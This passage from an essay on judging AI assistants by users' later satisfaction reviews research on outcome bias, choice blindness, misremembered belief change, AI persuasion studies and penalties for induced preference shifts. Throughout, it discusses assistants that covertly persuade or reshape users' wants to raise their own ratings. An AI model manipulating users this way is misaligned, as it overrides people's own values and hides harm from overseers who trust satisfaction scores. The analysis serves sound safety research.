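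Developers would not detect the problem from the reward model's scores either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public collection of human preferences after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping half of them left nothing useful to learn. Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 replies, and checked the choice with a model trained on the original labels. The model trained on half-swapped labels picked replies that were no better than random ones, but the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

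### Good decisions and good luck

A person who judges advice later knows how things turned out. That is the reason for waiting, but it can also distort the judgement, because good advice can turn out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate the thinking behind decisions, not the results. In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with an operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

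Only 20 students took part in this first experiment. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most thought they should take the outcome into account, so they may not have regarded this as a mistake. But the 44 who thought they shouldn't also rated the decision higher after a success, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96.

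The outcome can be good evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Users are usually in this position, because they can't see what the assistant knew. Luck also matters less in training than in judging a single physician, because the system learns from an average over many cases. Over many such operations, about 92 per cent would get the higher of the students' two ratings and 8 per cent the lower, which gives an average of 0.78 regardless of which patients are unlucky. Most of the outcome bias therefore cancels out, like the day-to-day errors of the bathroom scale.

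The effect of luck on ratings averages out only if there are many ratings. With rewards as rare as those from Byrnes's button, a system would learn partly from luck. The average can also be wrong if people punish bad results too harshly or too leniently. An assistant whose users never forgive a failure will learn not to recommend anything risky, even operations worth having.

Telling the judge about the alternatives can add another kind of luck. In a different experiment, Baron and Hershey described a man who chose a certain $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. In the simulated shop of RLHS, full information about the other televisions was harmless because their features were already fixed. When the choice is between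 two jobs, knowing how the other job would have gone makes the comparison more complete, but the judge may then blame the adviser for something nobody could have foreseen.

### Knowing that one is satisfied and knowing why

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. As Wu recounts, they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the shoppers gave reasons other than position for their choice, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when asked about it.

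Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy, because sceptics are wrong about what introspection was supposed to detect. A shopper may know that she likes the right-hand pair and be wrong only about why she likes it.

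This distinction helps designers of a scheme based on later judgement decide what to ask. People answering "How satisfied are you?" report a feeling or an evaluation. Luettgau and colleagues instead asked participants in their trial, "Did the advice make you feel better?" To answer that, people have to identify a cause, which they do poorly even in their own minds. But answers about satisfaction can be unreliable too, since the position of the stockings affected people's preferences as well as their explanations.

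An assistant's manner could influence a user's ratings without the user noticing. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. A user asked to rate a friendly chatbot's accuracy may likewise be rating its friendliness. Asking separate questions about accuracy, effort and tone would not necessarily stop tone from affecting the other ratings.

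People will even justify choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. By Wu's account, participants noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed participants had not just been afraid to say something odd.

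Wu repeated the trick with the task RLHF depends on. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies. On four of each person's trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9 per cent of the swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

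This result is less alarming for RLHF than it sounds. A real rating platform stores the choice before anyone could swap it, so 91 per cent is not the share of wrong labels. The participants were also judging unfamiliar replies in which they had no stake, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, so many of their preferences must have been weak. When moral and political opinions are swapped, people notice between a third and a half of the swaps. Someone with a strong preference between two very different things, such as a television and a radio, would surely notice a swap.

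The result is more worrying for later judgement, because someone looking back often has to say what they originally wanted. Wu cites studies in which people who had defended a swapped choice later preferred it, and in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. If people can come to approve of choices they never made, they presumably come to approve of their real choices even more readily. A user who took the new job on an assistant's advice has a reason to think it was right, whether or not it was. Misremembering one's earlier opinions would make this worse, and it also affects attempts to find out whether someone has changed.

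Finally, people may know something and not say it. In Wu's experiment, nine of the 50 participants described the swap in a final questionnaire but had not reported any swaps during the task. Wu suggests that people trust the set-up of an online study. They may also have been too polite to tell the researchers that their page was wrong. The platform would have recorded these participants as content. Li and colleagues mention a related problem in hospitals, where satisfaction surveys often produce uniformly high scores that hide real differences in care.

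### The case for asking anyway

Despite these faults, the numbers people give for their satisfaction predict what they do. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald analysed about 700,000 observations from surveys that had followed people in three countries over many years. People who reported low satisfaction were more likely to later leave their neighbourhood, partner or job, or go to hospital. The single satisfaction number predicted these actions better than a whole set of economic and social facts about the person. The relationship was also close to a straight line, so a step from 4 to 5 went with roughly the same change in the likelihood of these actions as a step from 7 to 8. People apparently use these scales quite consistently, although nobody has told them what each number means.

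This is strong evidence that the numbers carry information, but weaker evidence that they measure how life felt. In the cold-water experiment, the students nearly always chose the trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (the correlation between memory and choice was 0.80), yet most of them chose the trial with an extra 30 seconds of pain. So a report can predict what someone will do simply because the report and the action come from the same faulty memory.

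For the same reason, using behaviour instead of reports would not remove the problem. A system would infer from the students' choice of trial that they liked long ones. Expert opinion can have the same fault. In a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, doctors and nurses who had been in the room judged the patient's overall discomfort afterwards. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the worst and last moments dominated the staff's judgements too, and the length of the procedure had no influence.

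Developers could also use a language model as the judge. It doesn't have a human memory, but it is easy to persuade. Wu tested 15 models by calmly telling each that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine corrected this almost every time, while the other six accepted it in between 4 and 33 per cent of cases. When Wu instead described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical model switched about 91 per cent of the time. One model, DeepSeek-R1, almost never accepted a false description when it could see its earlier reasoning, but did so in over half of cases when it could see only its choice.

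Reports given in the moment avoid the errors of memory and would have revealed the problem with session B immediately. But they come before the consequences, so in Alice's case they would reward the soothing and the burgers every evening. Asking for them often also interrupts the person. Every substitute for later reports has its own weaknesses, so anyone who proposes one has to show that it is better for the purpose at hand.

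### Pain that patients remember and pain that doctors can reduce

A measure can be useful for research and still be a poor target, as the colonoscopy study illustrates. Patients rated their pain every minute, then evaluated the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. Their worst and last pain ratings predicted both evaluations well, but the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, made no significant difference to the evaluations.

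A researcher comparing two types of instrument can still learn something from remembered pain. If one type hurts less throughout, it will usually hurt less at its worst and at the end, so patients will remember it as less painful. Scharbert and colleagues found that, in everyday life, people's average report correlated at about 0.6 with both their best and their last report. Remembered pain works as a measure because of such correlations, which hold as long as nobody has a reason to change the ending without changing the rest.

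Doctors can improve patients' later ratings of an examination without making the examination any gentler. In 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman reported a randomised trial in which doctors left the tip of the colonoscope in place for up to three extra minutes at the end of some patients' examinations, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than what comes before. Those patients rated the whole procedure at 4.4 on a ten-point scale of unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others.

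The patients were also somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* treats the practice as a question of medical ethics. A doctor might defend the extra minutes as good for the patient, because the examination can find cancer early. That defence depends on the benefit to health. A clinic paid more when patients remember less pain would have just as much reason to add the minutes to a procedure that nobody needs to repeat. Its scores would improve, and a researcher who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the clinic had learned to hurt people less.

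Li and colleagues suggest that hospitals may improve patients' memories of a visit more efficiently by changing a few salient moments than by raising the general level of care. A manager who follows this advice can still care about the rest of the visit, but a system rewarded only for the patient's later satisfaction gains from improving the rest only to the extent that the patient's answer reflects the improvement.

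## How can one tell whether a mind has changed?

The easiest way to find out whether an assistant has changed someone's mind is to ask them, but they may misremember what they used to think. This is worse than ordinary forgetting because people who have changed their minds often remember their old opinion as closer to the new one than it was. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people sometimes don't even notice that they have responded to something.

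### Remembering the wrong opinion

In 1973, the psychologists Goethals and Reckman published an experiment on bussing, the policy of taking children to schools in other areas to achieve racial integration. They first asked high-school students for their opinions on several social issues. A couple of weeks later, students who agreed about bussing met in small groups to discuss it. Each group included someone secretly working for the researchers, who argued strongly for the opposite view. The students tended to move towards that view. When the researchers asked them to recall their first answers, they recalled answers closer to their new opinions than to their original ones.

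Dean reports in *Our Secret Attitude Changes* that, after a discussion, students who had favoured bussing remembered having opposed it and said the discussion had not significantly changed their views. A control group that had no discussion remembered its earlier answers correctly, so the passage of time doesn't explain the mistakes.

In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) measured how much of a change in their own beliefs people fail to notice. They asked psychology students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and invited those with a clear opinion to an experiment 6 to 11 weeks later, where each student read a text of about 1,900 words that presented the research from one side. The students then stated their current belief, handed in the sheet and tried to recall their original answer. In the table, 1 means complete confidence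 in the student's original view, 5 means unsure and 9 means complete confidence in the opposite view.

| Text the student read | Original answer | Answer after reading | Original answer as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Opposing, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Agreeing, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Agreeing, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

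Students who read a text opposing their view changed their answers by nearly 1.8 points on average, but they remembered a change of only 0.44, about a quarter as much. Students who read an agreeing text misremembered their original answer by only 0.42 points after the same wait, compared with 1.3 or more for those who read an opposing text. How well students remembered the text made no difference.

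Wolfe and Williams cite an explanation by the psychologist Michael Ross. To recall an old opinion, people start from their present one and ask whether they are likely to have changed. For most opinions, they assume they haven't.

The students had little at stake, since presumably few of them had children, and the question was about a fact. People probably remember long-held and emotional opinions better. Still, if Alice's assistant asks her after a year whether she wants the same things as when she started, a sincere yes is weak evidence that she does. Wolfe and Williams could detect the change only because they had kept the students' original answers.

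### Opinions that arrive while writing

People can also miss an influence while it is happening. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that was set up to suggest text favouring one side. People who used it argued for that side more often, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had moved the same way. Most of them had not noticed that the assistant was biased.

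Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, on issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. These surveys came straight after the writing, so they show that an unnoticed shift can happen but not that it lasts.

An auditor who reads people's posts instead of relying on their memories can also be misled, because writing tools can change the views a post expresses. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes research in which language models improved people's posts on contested topics. The models shifted the posts' positions even when instructed to preserve the meaning. Someone's posts could therefore drift towards gun control over a year without any change in the writer's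 opinion.

Satisfaction with a choice is no better a sign of whether a mind has changed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that steered people towards particular products, and measured how much participants valued their selections by whether they kept the product or took cash. People in the persuasion groups valued their selections at least as much as people who had chosen freely, and the steering could be detected only by comparing what the groups chose.

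### Three ways for an answer to change

A record of earlier answers solves the memory problem, but the same number can mean different things at different times. In a 1976 paper on programmes meant to improve how organisations work, Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager described three kinds of change. Suppose Alice rates how well she is eating at 4 out of 10 when she gets her assistant, and three months later she rates it at 8.

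She may be eating better by the same standard as before, which Golembiewski and colleagues call *alpha change*. Or she may be eating exactly as she did but have become more lenient, so that a week she would once have rated 4 now gets an 8. This is *beta change*, a change in how she uses the scale. The meaning of "eating well" may also have changed for her, for example from eating vegetables to eating without guilt. This is *gamma change*. Her two ratings are then of different things, so the difference of 4 points doesn't measure anything.

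A system rewarded for Alice's rating gets the same credit in all three cases. For Golembiewski and colleagues, beta and gamma change made it harder to find out whether a programme had worked, but someone looking for a case like Bob's wants to find a changed standard. The next section discusses whether Alice's new standard is a better one.

Health researchers meet the same problem in patients who adapt to illness. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54 per cent rated their quality of life as good or excellent. They may have been living well by anyone's standard, come to expect less, or changed their idea of a good life.

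Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz published an influential model of such adaptation in the same year. They use the term *response shift* for a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, which can come from new internal standards, new priorities or a new idea of what the question is about. Someone who can no longer run may start to care less about sport and more about friends, and then rate their life as highly as before. In a treatment trial, a response shift can hide a real benefit or make one appear where there is none.

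### Rating the past again

Researchers often look for response shift with a *then-test*. After treatment, patients rate their present state and also rate, by their present standards, their state before treatment. Suppose a patient rates her energy at 6 both before and after an operation, but in the then-test she rates her earlier energy at 4. The researcher concludes that her energy has improved by 2 points, from 4 to 6. The researcher also estimates that her standards have risen by 2 points, because her rating of the same period fell from 6 to 4.

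This method needs only one extra question, and it can correct for a change in how she uses the scale if she correctly remembers how much energy she had. But the researcher cannot tell a new standard from a bad memory, since either would turn the 6 into a 4.

Michael Conway and Michael Ross demonstrated the danger in 1984 with a course on study skills. Students who had taken the course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course had not improved their grades, but the students apparently expected it to help and adjusted their memories to fit. This is the opposite of the error in the bussing experiment, where people assumed they had stayed the same and so overlooked a change. An assistant that keeps telling its users how much they have improved could raise its then-test results without helping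 them.

The then-test suits questions about past facts better than questions about past evaluations. A patient's energy before an operation was a fact about her body, separate from the rating she gave it, and she can try to remember it. Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories was itself an evaluation, so asking him to rate his old attitude by his present standards would only get the influenced Bob's opinion of the natural Bob.

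Having a person rate the same material twice is a better check on standards, because the person doesn't need to remember anything. An auditor could describe an imaginary week of meals and have Alice rate the description when she gets her assistant and again three months later. If her rating rises from 4 to 7, her standard has become more lenient. Gary King and colleagues proposed descriptions of this kind, called *anchoring vignettes*, in 2004 to make survey answers from different countries comparable.

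A change in what a question means is harder to detect. In 2005, Frans Oort showed how to look for one in the correlations between a group's answers. If the people most satisfied with their eating were at first those who ate vegetables and later those who felt no guilt, the question has probably changed its meaning for the group. This method requires many people, because one person's few answers don't reveal such a pattern.

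Asking people about their preferences can change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* describes measuring preferences as an intervention in how they form. In a classic example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. An auditor who questions Alice every week about her values may make her think about them more than the assistant does. It therefore helps to ask people who don't have the assistant the same questions equally often.

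### The Alice who never had an assistant

The vignette can show that Alice's standard has moved, but not that her assistant moved it. That takes a comparison with the inaction baseline of Carroll and colleagues. Write $Y_i(1)$ for what person $i$ wants after three months with the assistant, and $Y_i(0)$ for what the same person would have wanted after three months without it. The assistant's effect on that person is

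$$\tau_i=Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$$

Alice had the assistant, so her $Y_i(0)$ never happened, and neither a better questionnaire nor a brain scan could measure it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Alice's earlier answers are a poor substitute, since she would have changed anyway and might have been ordering burgers by March even without an assistant. *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence that wants shift with hunger, stress, age and the passage of time. For example, people plan to be patient about a distant reward, then prefer the quick option when the moment comes.

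Researchers can estimate the average of $\tau_i$ over many people by deciding at random who gets the assistant. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the people without the assistant show how the others would have developed without it. The estimate is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

But the average effect can be zero even when an assistant has shifted everyone's opinion. Suppose it agrees with whatever its users say, and so moves half of them half a standard deviation to the left and the other half the same distance to the right. Researchers could detect this from the spread of opinion, because the variance would rise from 1 to 1.25 if the direction of the shift had nothing to do with where people started. If the assistant instead converted as many sceptics into believers as believers into sceptics, the spread could stay the same. Researchers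 would then need people's earlier answers to see whether more of the assistant's users had switched sides than people in the control group.

### How far must one person's score move?

Measurement error makes it hard to tell even whether Alice's answers have changed, whatever the cause. People give slightly different answers on different days for no particular reason. *Test-retest reliability* is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people when nothing about them is supposed to have changed. A reliability of 0.8, which is respectable for a questionnaire, implies that a fifth of the variance in scores is noise.

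Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of scores in the population and $\rho$ the reliability. The error in one score then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, or $0.45\sigma$ when $\rho=0.8$. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, and the errors combine to give

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}=\sigma\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63\,\sigma$$

For someone who hasn't changed, 95 per cent of measured differences fall within 1.96 times this amount:

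$$1.96\times0.63\,\sigma\approx1.24\,\sigma$$

So Alice's score has to move by about 1.24 standard deviations before the change stands out from measurement error. On a 100-point attitude scale where people's scores have a standard deviation of 25, that is 31 points. Clinical psychologists use the same calculation to decide whether one patient has improved. With a reliability of 0.9, the threshold is still 0.88 standard deviations.

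A measured change below the threshold may still be real. Someone whose view has moved by exactly the threshold, 1.24 standard deviations, has only an even chance of a measured difference that large. One unchanged person in 20 will pass the threshold by luck, so a company that checked a million users whose views had not moved would flag 50,000 of them.

Asking more often lowers the threshold, which falls to $1.24\,\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ if the auditor averages $k$ separate measurements before and $k$ after. Twelve measurements on each side would bring it to $0.36\,\sigma$. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they won't be if Alice remembers what she said last time or is in a bad mood all month.

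Groups benefit from the same averaging without anyone having to answer twelve times. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the difference between their average changes stands out once it exceeds

$$1.24\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

This is 0.18 standard deviations for groups of 100 and about 0.055 for groups of 1,000. Real studies need somewhat more people, because views also change for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

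### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured changes in political opinion on a large scale. People in the UK rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political, which shows how much ratings change without any attempt at persuasion.

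Compared with this control group, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition shifted agreement by 8.3 points. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. Someone who switches sides has changed their answer but not necessarily their mind, since they may be saying what they think the researchers want to hear.

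In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants again, a median of 10 months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. As the researchers argue, politeness or inattention would be unlikely to produce an effect that lasts for months, but most of the original effect was gone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

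These conversations seem to have changed beliefs more than standards. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and the AI systems lost their advantage over the debaters when they had to write as briefly and slowly as people do. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People who had heard many false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had made things up, so asking them would not have revealed the false claims either.

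An assistant that influences its users in ordinary life would seldom get 14 minutes of their attention for one proposal. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

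Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a persuasive conversation.

If the three groups were equal in size and the questions had a reliability of 0.8, the formula above gives a threshold of about 0.054 standard deviations. The covert effect of 0.034 would be below it, so the experiment is better evidence that this effect was small than that it was exactly 1 point. A user who moved by the average amount in either persuaded group would have looked unchanged when measured alone, since even the larger average, 0.36, is far below the threshold of 1.24 for one person.

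The finding is reassuring about covert political argument, but less so about Alice. The covert chatbot pushed against people's existing views, on a subject that may not have come up often. An assistant that maximises its users' satisfaction would push where they are easiest to influence, and Alice's assistant talks to her about food every day. The comparison group also had a chatbot, so the experiment measures only the effect of the covert instructions. The inaction baseline would also require comparing eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot against eight weeks without one.

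Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside such studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. This is evidence against large, obvious effects. A slow shift among people who all use similar chatbots would be hard to detect, because nobody has set aside a comparison group that doesn't use them.

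### Predicting a shift and penalising it

A developer would rather know how a system will influence people before releasing it. In 2022, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a method for predicting this influence for recommender systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts*. They train a model on records of what existing recommenders showed people and what people chose. The model infers a user's preferences at each moment and predicts how they will develop. The developer can then use it to estimate how the same user's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

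The next step is to decide which shifts are acceptable. The 2022 method compares the predicted preferences with a reference path of "safe" shifts, such as the inaction baseline. The developer can then calculate that baseline, though only as a prediction. In outline, the new recommender then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(\text{engagement}_t-\lambda\,d(u_t,u_t^{\text{safe}})\big)\right]$$

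Here $u_t$ represents the user's predicted preferences at step $t$, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents the preferences on the reference path, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

In the earlier example, the system gets 90 more per step from Bob if it converts him than if it leaves him alone. If the converted Bob is at a distance of 1 from the natural one, the penalty outweighs this gain in the long run once $\lambda$ is above 90. With $\lambda$ at 50, the recommender would still convert him. The right value depends on the units in which the system records engagement, and to set it the developer has to know roughly how much the system gains from the influence. The penalty would also apply equally to Diana's trainer, whose nudges many people would welcome.

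Carroll and his co-authors tested the method on simulated users. The learned model estimated the users' preferences well and predicted how they would respond to new recommenders. Recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulating the users and still kept them engaged. The researchers could check this because they had written the simulation, so they knew each user's true preferences and could rerun the same user with a different recommender.

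With real people, neither check is possible. A click may reflect a preference, boredom or the position of a video on the screen, and the model would have to learn to tell these apart using data that contain only clicks. Its predictions about a new recommender also become less reliable the less that recommender resembles the old ones, and the records contain no examples of kinds of influence that no existing system has tried. The recommender is therefore not penalised for changing users in ways the model fails to predict. The experiment shows that the method can work when the model of the user is good. A randomised trial after release could test whether the model is good enough, but only for the group as a whole. Some later designs try to avoid measuring the change.

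### What an auditor could establish today

A company that runs an assistant could use existing methods to get a fairly good answer for a group of users. It could record what new users want before their first conversation, randomly assign them to a version of the assistant or a waiting list, and ask everyone the same questions some months later, with vignettes to detect whether their standards had changed. With 1,000 people in each group, it could detect an average shift of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, even if nobody had noticed it. It would learn much less about changes that go in different directions for different people or take years.

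Outside auditors rarely control who gets a system, but they can examine what it tells people. The CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which 160 ChatGPT users asked the same political questions from their own accounts shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of them switched on and twice with it off, and two other AI models rated the answers for political slant. Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than answers without memory differed from each other. With memory on, the answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

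*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a repeat of the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. Memory still made a difference, but the lean towards the user's party was weaker, at 0.08 standard deviations, and could have been due to chance. Both analyses are preliminary. The researchers could compare answers with and without memory in a single account because a chatbot, unlike its user, can answer the same question again without its memory of the user. The audits therefore show what ChatGPT told these people, but not whether it changed what they think.

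An auditor with a record of an individual's views from before the first conversation could establish that those views had changed greatly. Bob's swing from loathing conspiracy theories to demanding them would exceed any plausible measurement error. Transcripts would show what the system had told him and whether his views moved soon afterwards. Without the earlier record, the auditor would have to rely on Bob's memory, and he might well say that he had always held his current views. Even with the record, the auditor couldn't rule out that a friend or a film had changed Bob's mind, or that he would have reached the same views on his own.

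An auditor could detect temporary influence by switching an assistant on in some weeks and off in others, in random order, and comparing the person's answers. Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient this way. The method would work for Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, because he returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops influencing him. If he stayed a conspiracy theorist after the first week, his answers in all the later weeks would look the same with the assistant on or off, and the auditor would find no effect.

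## Which of a person's selves should be the judge?

Even if an auditor could prove that an assistant had turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that would not show that the assistant had served him badly. Natural Bob and influenced Bob would disagree about whether it had, and the final-reward objective counts only influenced Bob's answer. People also often defer to a later self when making decisions about their own lives, and philosophers disagree about when they should.

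### Being glad afterwards

One evening, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), she argues that this is usually a good way to decide, but that it can fail even when the later gladness is sincere, reasonable and well informed.

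In one of Harman's cases, a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would love the child and would never wish it away. Harman thinks she should still wait, because her life would go much better if she did. In another case, parents can choose a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. If they refuse, they will come to love a child shaped by deafness, and they and the child will probably be glad of the choice. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant. That conclusion depends on her view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people reject, but her conclusion about the fourteen-year-old does not.

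Harman uses these cases against a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. It holds that if people reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when they will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, they should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth and a better-informed future self is therefore a kind of expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and that changes. A mother has good reason to be glad that her child exists because she loves the child, but a girl who has not yet conceived does not have this reason.

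One might object that the girl would be glad either way, since she would also love a child she had later, so perhaps she should ask which choice would make her more glad. Harman replies with the example of Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would be more intensely glad to have that child than she would ever be to have been prudent. An assistant that maximised Mary's final judgement would encourage her to have the fifth child, without needing to deceive her.

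The philosopher Caspar Hare proposed a simpler diagnosis to Harman, that nobody can justify an action by a fact that depends on their doing it. This would handle the case of Bob, who approves of the conspiracy theories only because the system showed them to him. Harman thinks it may miss other cases. There might be an action that someone ought to take but would prefer not to have taken, whether or not they took it. That preference would not depend on the action, but following it would still be a mistake. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist.

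On Harman's account, later gladness is evidence that a choice was right, but other facts can defeat that evidence. Gladness is weak evidence if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Waiting can expose misleading evidence, as it did for the customers who had bought the wrong television, but it doesn't correct for attachment, which tends to grow.

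### Sour grapes and vampires

Satisfaction can also come from giving up. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour to illustrate *adaptive preferences*. These are wants that shrink to fit what is available, through a process that the person neither directs nor notices. He contrasted them with wants that people change deliberately, such as by training themselves to live on less. If people want little because they can get little, he argued, satisfying their wants is a poor measure of how well a society treats them. Alice's satisfaction would be an equally poor measure of an assistant that persuaded her to stop hoping for better health.

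The main objection is that outsiders can easily mistake wisdom for sour grapes. As Harman recounts, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticises the view that a deaf person who prefers their own life to a hearing one is merely making the best of a bad situation. Many of the people with disabilities whom Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed rated their lives highly. Anyone who dismisses these ratings as adaptation can ignore whatever disabled people say about their own lives. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people can have good reason to act on adaptive preferences that they endorse on reflection, but the self that reflects may also have adapted.

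L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. All their friends who have done it are delighted and say no human could understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and also changes what they care about. So they cannot decide by imagining the experience and asking how much they would value it. She suggests they could instead decide based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

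Critics reply that people can learn from others. Someone unsure about becoming a parent can look at how parents with similar lives feel and estimate their own chances of feeling the same. Paul answers that a person who decides on such statistics is no longer choosing from their own point of view. An AI assistant with excellent statistics of this kind could predict very accurately that Alice would approve of becoming someone else, just as the vampires' friends can predict that they would enjoy becoming vampires themselves. Neither prediction gives the present self a reason to accept the later self's standards.

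### A weighted vote

If no single self has all the authority, perhaps each should have some. Richard Pettigrew takes this view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), where he describes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that his values would probably change if he did.

One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and working in conservation. She puts some value on directing her own work, so conservation would suit her as she is. But police work would probably teach her to value conformity, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now.

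Pettigrew's solution is to give each outcome *o* a weighted average of the values that the different selves place on it:

$$U(o)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i w_i=1$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is the value that self $i$ places on outcome $o$, and $w_i$ is that self's weight. For each option, the person then multiplies each outcome's average by their present estimate of how likely that outcome is and adds up the results. They choose the option with the highest total.

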